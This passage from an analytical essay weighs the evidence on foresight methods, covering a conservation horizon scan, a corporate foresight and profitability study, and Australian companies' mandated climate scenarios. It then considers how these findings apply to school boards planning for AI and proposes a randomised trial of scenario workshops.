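The review also checked whether 12 conservation organisations had taken up the topics, a measure closer to the purpose of scanning. The share of organisations working on a topic rose for nine topics and fell for six. Some of those falls may have been sensible, since four topics had come to little or nothing. Still, newspaper coverage of a topic doesn't necessarily lead anyone to act on it.

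Neither measure counts the important changes that the scan missed. Tracking the candidates that participants rejected in 2009 would help. If 22 of 30 rejected topics had also grown, the same proportion as among the chosen ones, the participants' choice would have added nothing. This comparison needs a record of what the scanners rejected and why, which many scans lack. *A scoping review of horizon scanning approaches* (O'Connor, Eastaugh and colleagues, 2025) found five published scans for new research methods, and none clearly reported how the scanners had filtered their signals.

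The conservation scan is at least cheap, with a budget of £9,000 a year, presumably not counting the participants' time. For the first scan, that would be £1,800 for each topic that became important. A conservation charity that acted early on even one of those topics could easily have got its money's worth.

### Foresight and company profits

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, tested whether foresight is linked to how well firms perform. In late 2008 they asked managers at large European companies 35 questions about how their firm scanned for change, interpreted it and tried out responses. They used ten more questions, on how complex and volatile the firm's environment was, to judge how much foresight it needed. They classed a firm as "vigilant" if its practices matched that need, "vulnerable" or "in danger" if they fell short, and "neurotic"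 if they exceeded it.

In 2015, vigilant firms made up 63% of the most profitable fifth of companies in their industries but only 24% of the least profitable fifth. Their average profit margin before interest, tax and depreciation was 16%, compared with 12% for the whole sample. Their market value had grown by 75% in seven years, compared with 25% for the sample. The neurotic firms' market value had fallen by 6%, which suggests that a company can have too much foresight, though the comparison must have included few such firms.

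These differences are large, but the groups are small. Rohrbeck and Kum invited 467 firms, got usable answers from 83, and found profit figures for 70 and market values for 42. The 63% appears to be ten firms out of 16. They called any difference above 15% significant instead of calculating how often chance would produce one that large, and in a group of 16, three firms are enough to produce it. They also recruited companies that already practised foresight, so the study can't compare firms that practise foresight with firms that don't.

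Missing firms could make the results look better than they are. There were about 30 vigilant firms in 2008, but the figures on changes in their industry position seem to cover only 20. Of these, eight rose, 11 stayed put and one fell. The other ten may have gone bankrupt, merged or not published accounts. If none of them rose, the share of vigilant firms that improved would drop from 40% to 27%, still well above the 9% for other firms, so survivorship alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But if all ten did badly, 11 vigilant firms would have fallen and only eight risen.

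Profitable companies can also afford more foresight, so profits could be the cause of foresight rather than its result. Rohrbeck and Kum tested for this and found that in 2008 the most profitable firms were less well prepared than the least profitable. This counts against the simplest kind of reverse causation, but vigilant firms may then have had more room to rise. If they started lower in their industries, more of them would have risen even if foresight did nothing.

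A return to average wouldn't by itself explain why vigilant firms ended up above average. They may have been strong companies that the 2008 financial crisis had hit unusually hard, or they may have spent more on research or had better managers. Rohrbeck and Kum didn't control for past performance, research spending or ownership, and they recommend that larger studies do so. The study makes it somewhat more likely that well-matched foresight helps companies, but its 33% profitability advantage isn't a reliable estimate of the return on a foresight team.

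### Scenarios that companies have to write

Even a good method can't improve decisions if nobody uses the results. A 2026 study by Belinda Wade and others, summarised by Chermack and colleagues, examined mandated climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies in six sectors exposed to climate change. In their public reports, most of the companies said little about how they had built their scenarios, what they had assumed or how the scenarios had informed strategy. Only some showed a concrete change in investment, business model or risk management. The companies also used such different temperature projections and data that investors couldn't easily compare one company with another, and a company could choose a scenario that suited it.

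Wade's team relied on public documents, which may understate how much companies use their scenarios, since a company has reason to hide a change of strategy from its competitors. The documents may also overstate it, because a company can credit its scenarios with an investment it had already planned. The first reports under Australia's new disclosure law still vary. Insurance Business' *Finity flags inconsistencies in first mandatory climate reports* describes an actuarial firm's review of 26 of these reports, which found that the same rules produced substantially different outputs.

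Some of the companies had left the work to consultants, and Wade's team thinks they may have missed the chance to learn from it. If a legislature made every school board publish AI scenarios, boards could likewise buy similar documents from a few suppliers and learn little from them. The legislature might get more from asking each board to name one decision that its scenarios had changed, or to explain why they had changed none.

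### How far this carries over to AI

Studies of AI futures have mostly measured things other than judgement, such as the accuracy of AI 2027, the signals AI scanning tools find and the time AI saves planners. None of these studies compares people who used AI scenarios with similar people who didn't. In May 2026, Chermack and colleagues called the use of AI in scenario planning under-explored. Several papers on the topic submitted to their journal's special issue did not pass review.

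The findings about how people think should carry over fairly well to AI, since there is no reason to expect people in an AI company to be less attached to a successful strategy than players in a business game. The findings on confidence are more worrying, because the undergraduates who became more confident were forecasting distant matters they knew little about, and most school boards are in that position with AI. A vivid set of AI scenarios might make their members more confident but no better informed.

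The benefits of early notice depend on how fast a field moves. A conservation charity that hears about microplastics several years early has time to hire a specialist and start a campaign. In AI, a strange result can become common knowledge within months, so a yearly scan might not catch it before then. Sutherland and Ockendon also report that they have particularly struggled to find participants who understand the wide range of new technologies well, which would be a greater handicap in a scan about AI.

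Rapid change also makes it more valuable to keep options open, at least for purchases like software, which can be out of date before the contract ends. If the transport experts' shift towards flexible choices is real, it would therefore be worth more to a school board buying an AI tutor than to a port building a railway line.

### A trial that would settle more

Researchers could test whether scenario planning improves judgement with a randomised trial. They could recruit school boards that were about to choose AI software and randomly assign half of them to a two-day scenario workshop. The other boards would spend two days discussing the same facts with an equally good facilitator, so that extra time or information would not explain any difference between the groups.

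If 40% of boards would normally insist on a right to cancel, and scenarios raised this to 60%, the trial would need about 97 boards in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. That is far more than the 27 experts at the federal agency, but the United States has about 13,000 school districts to recruit from. A third group of the same size could use forecasts and probabilities instead of scenarios, which would test the two sides of that dispute against each other.

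Before and after the workshop, every board member would forecast 20 measurable developments over the next 18 months, giving a range they were 90% sure would contain each result. The researchers would score these ranges once the outcomes were known. They could also search board minutes for the first mention of each change that turned out to matter, to see how early the board noticed it, and count false alarms. Outside judges who didn't know which group a board belonged to would assess its contract, based both on what the board could have known when it signed and on how things turned out. Some boards should face a choice in which the existing plan is still the best one, so that needless changes of mind don't count in the workshop's favour.

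Effects on pupils would be the hardest to detect. With 97 boards in each group, the trial could reliably find only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more between boards, which is a lot to expect from a two-day workshop. The other measures could produce results within two years, whereas some of the transport experts' recommendations can't be judged until the 2040s.
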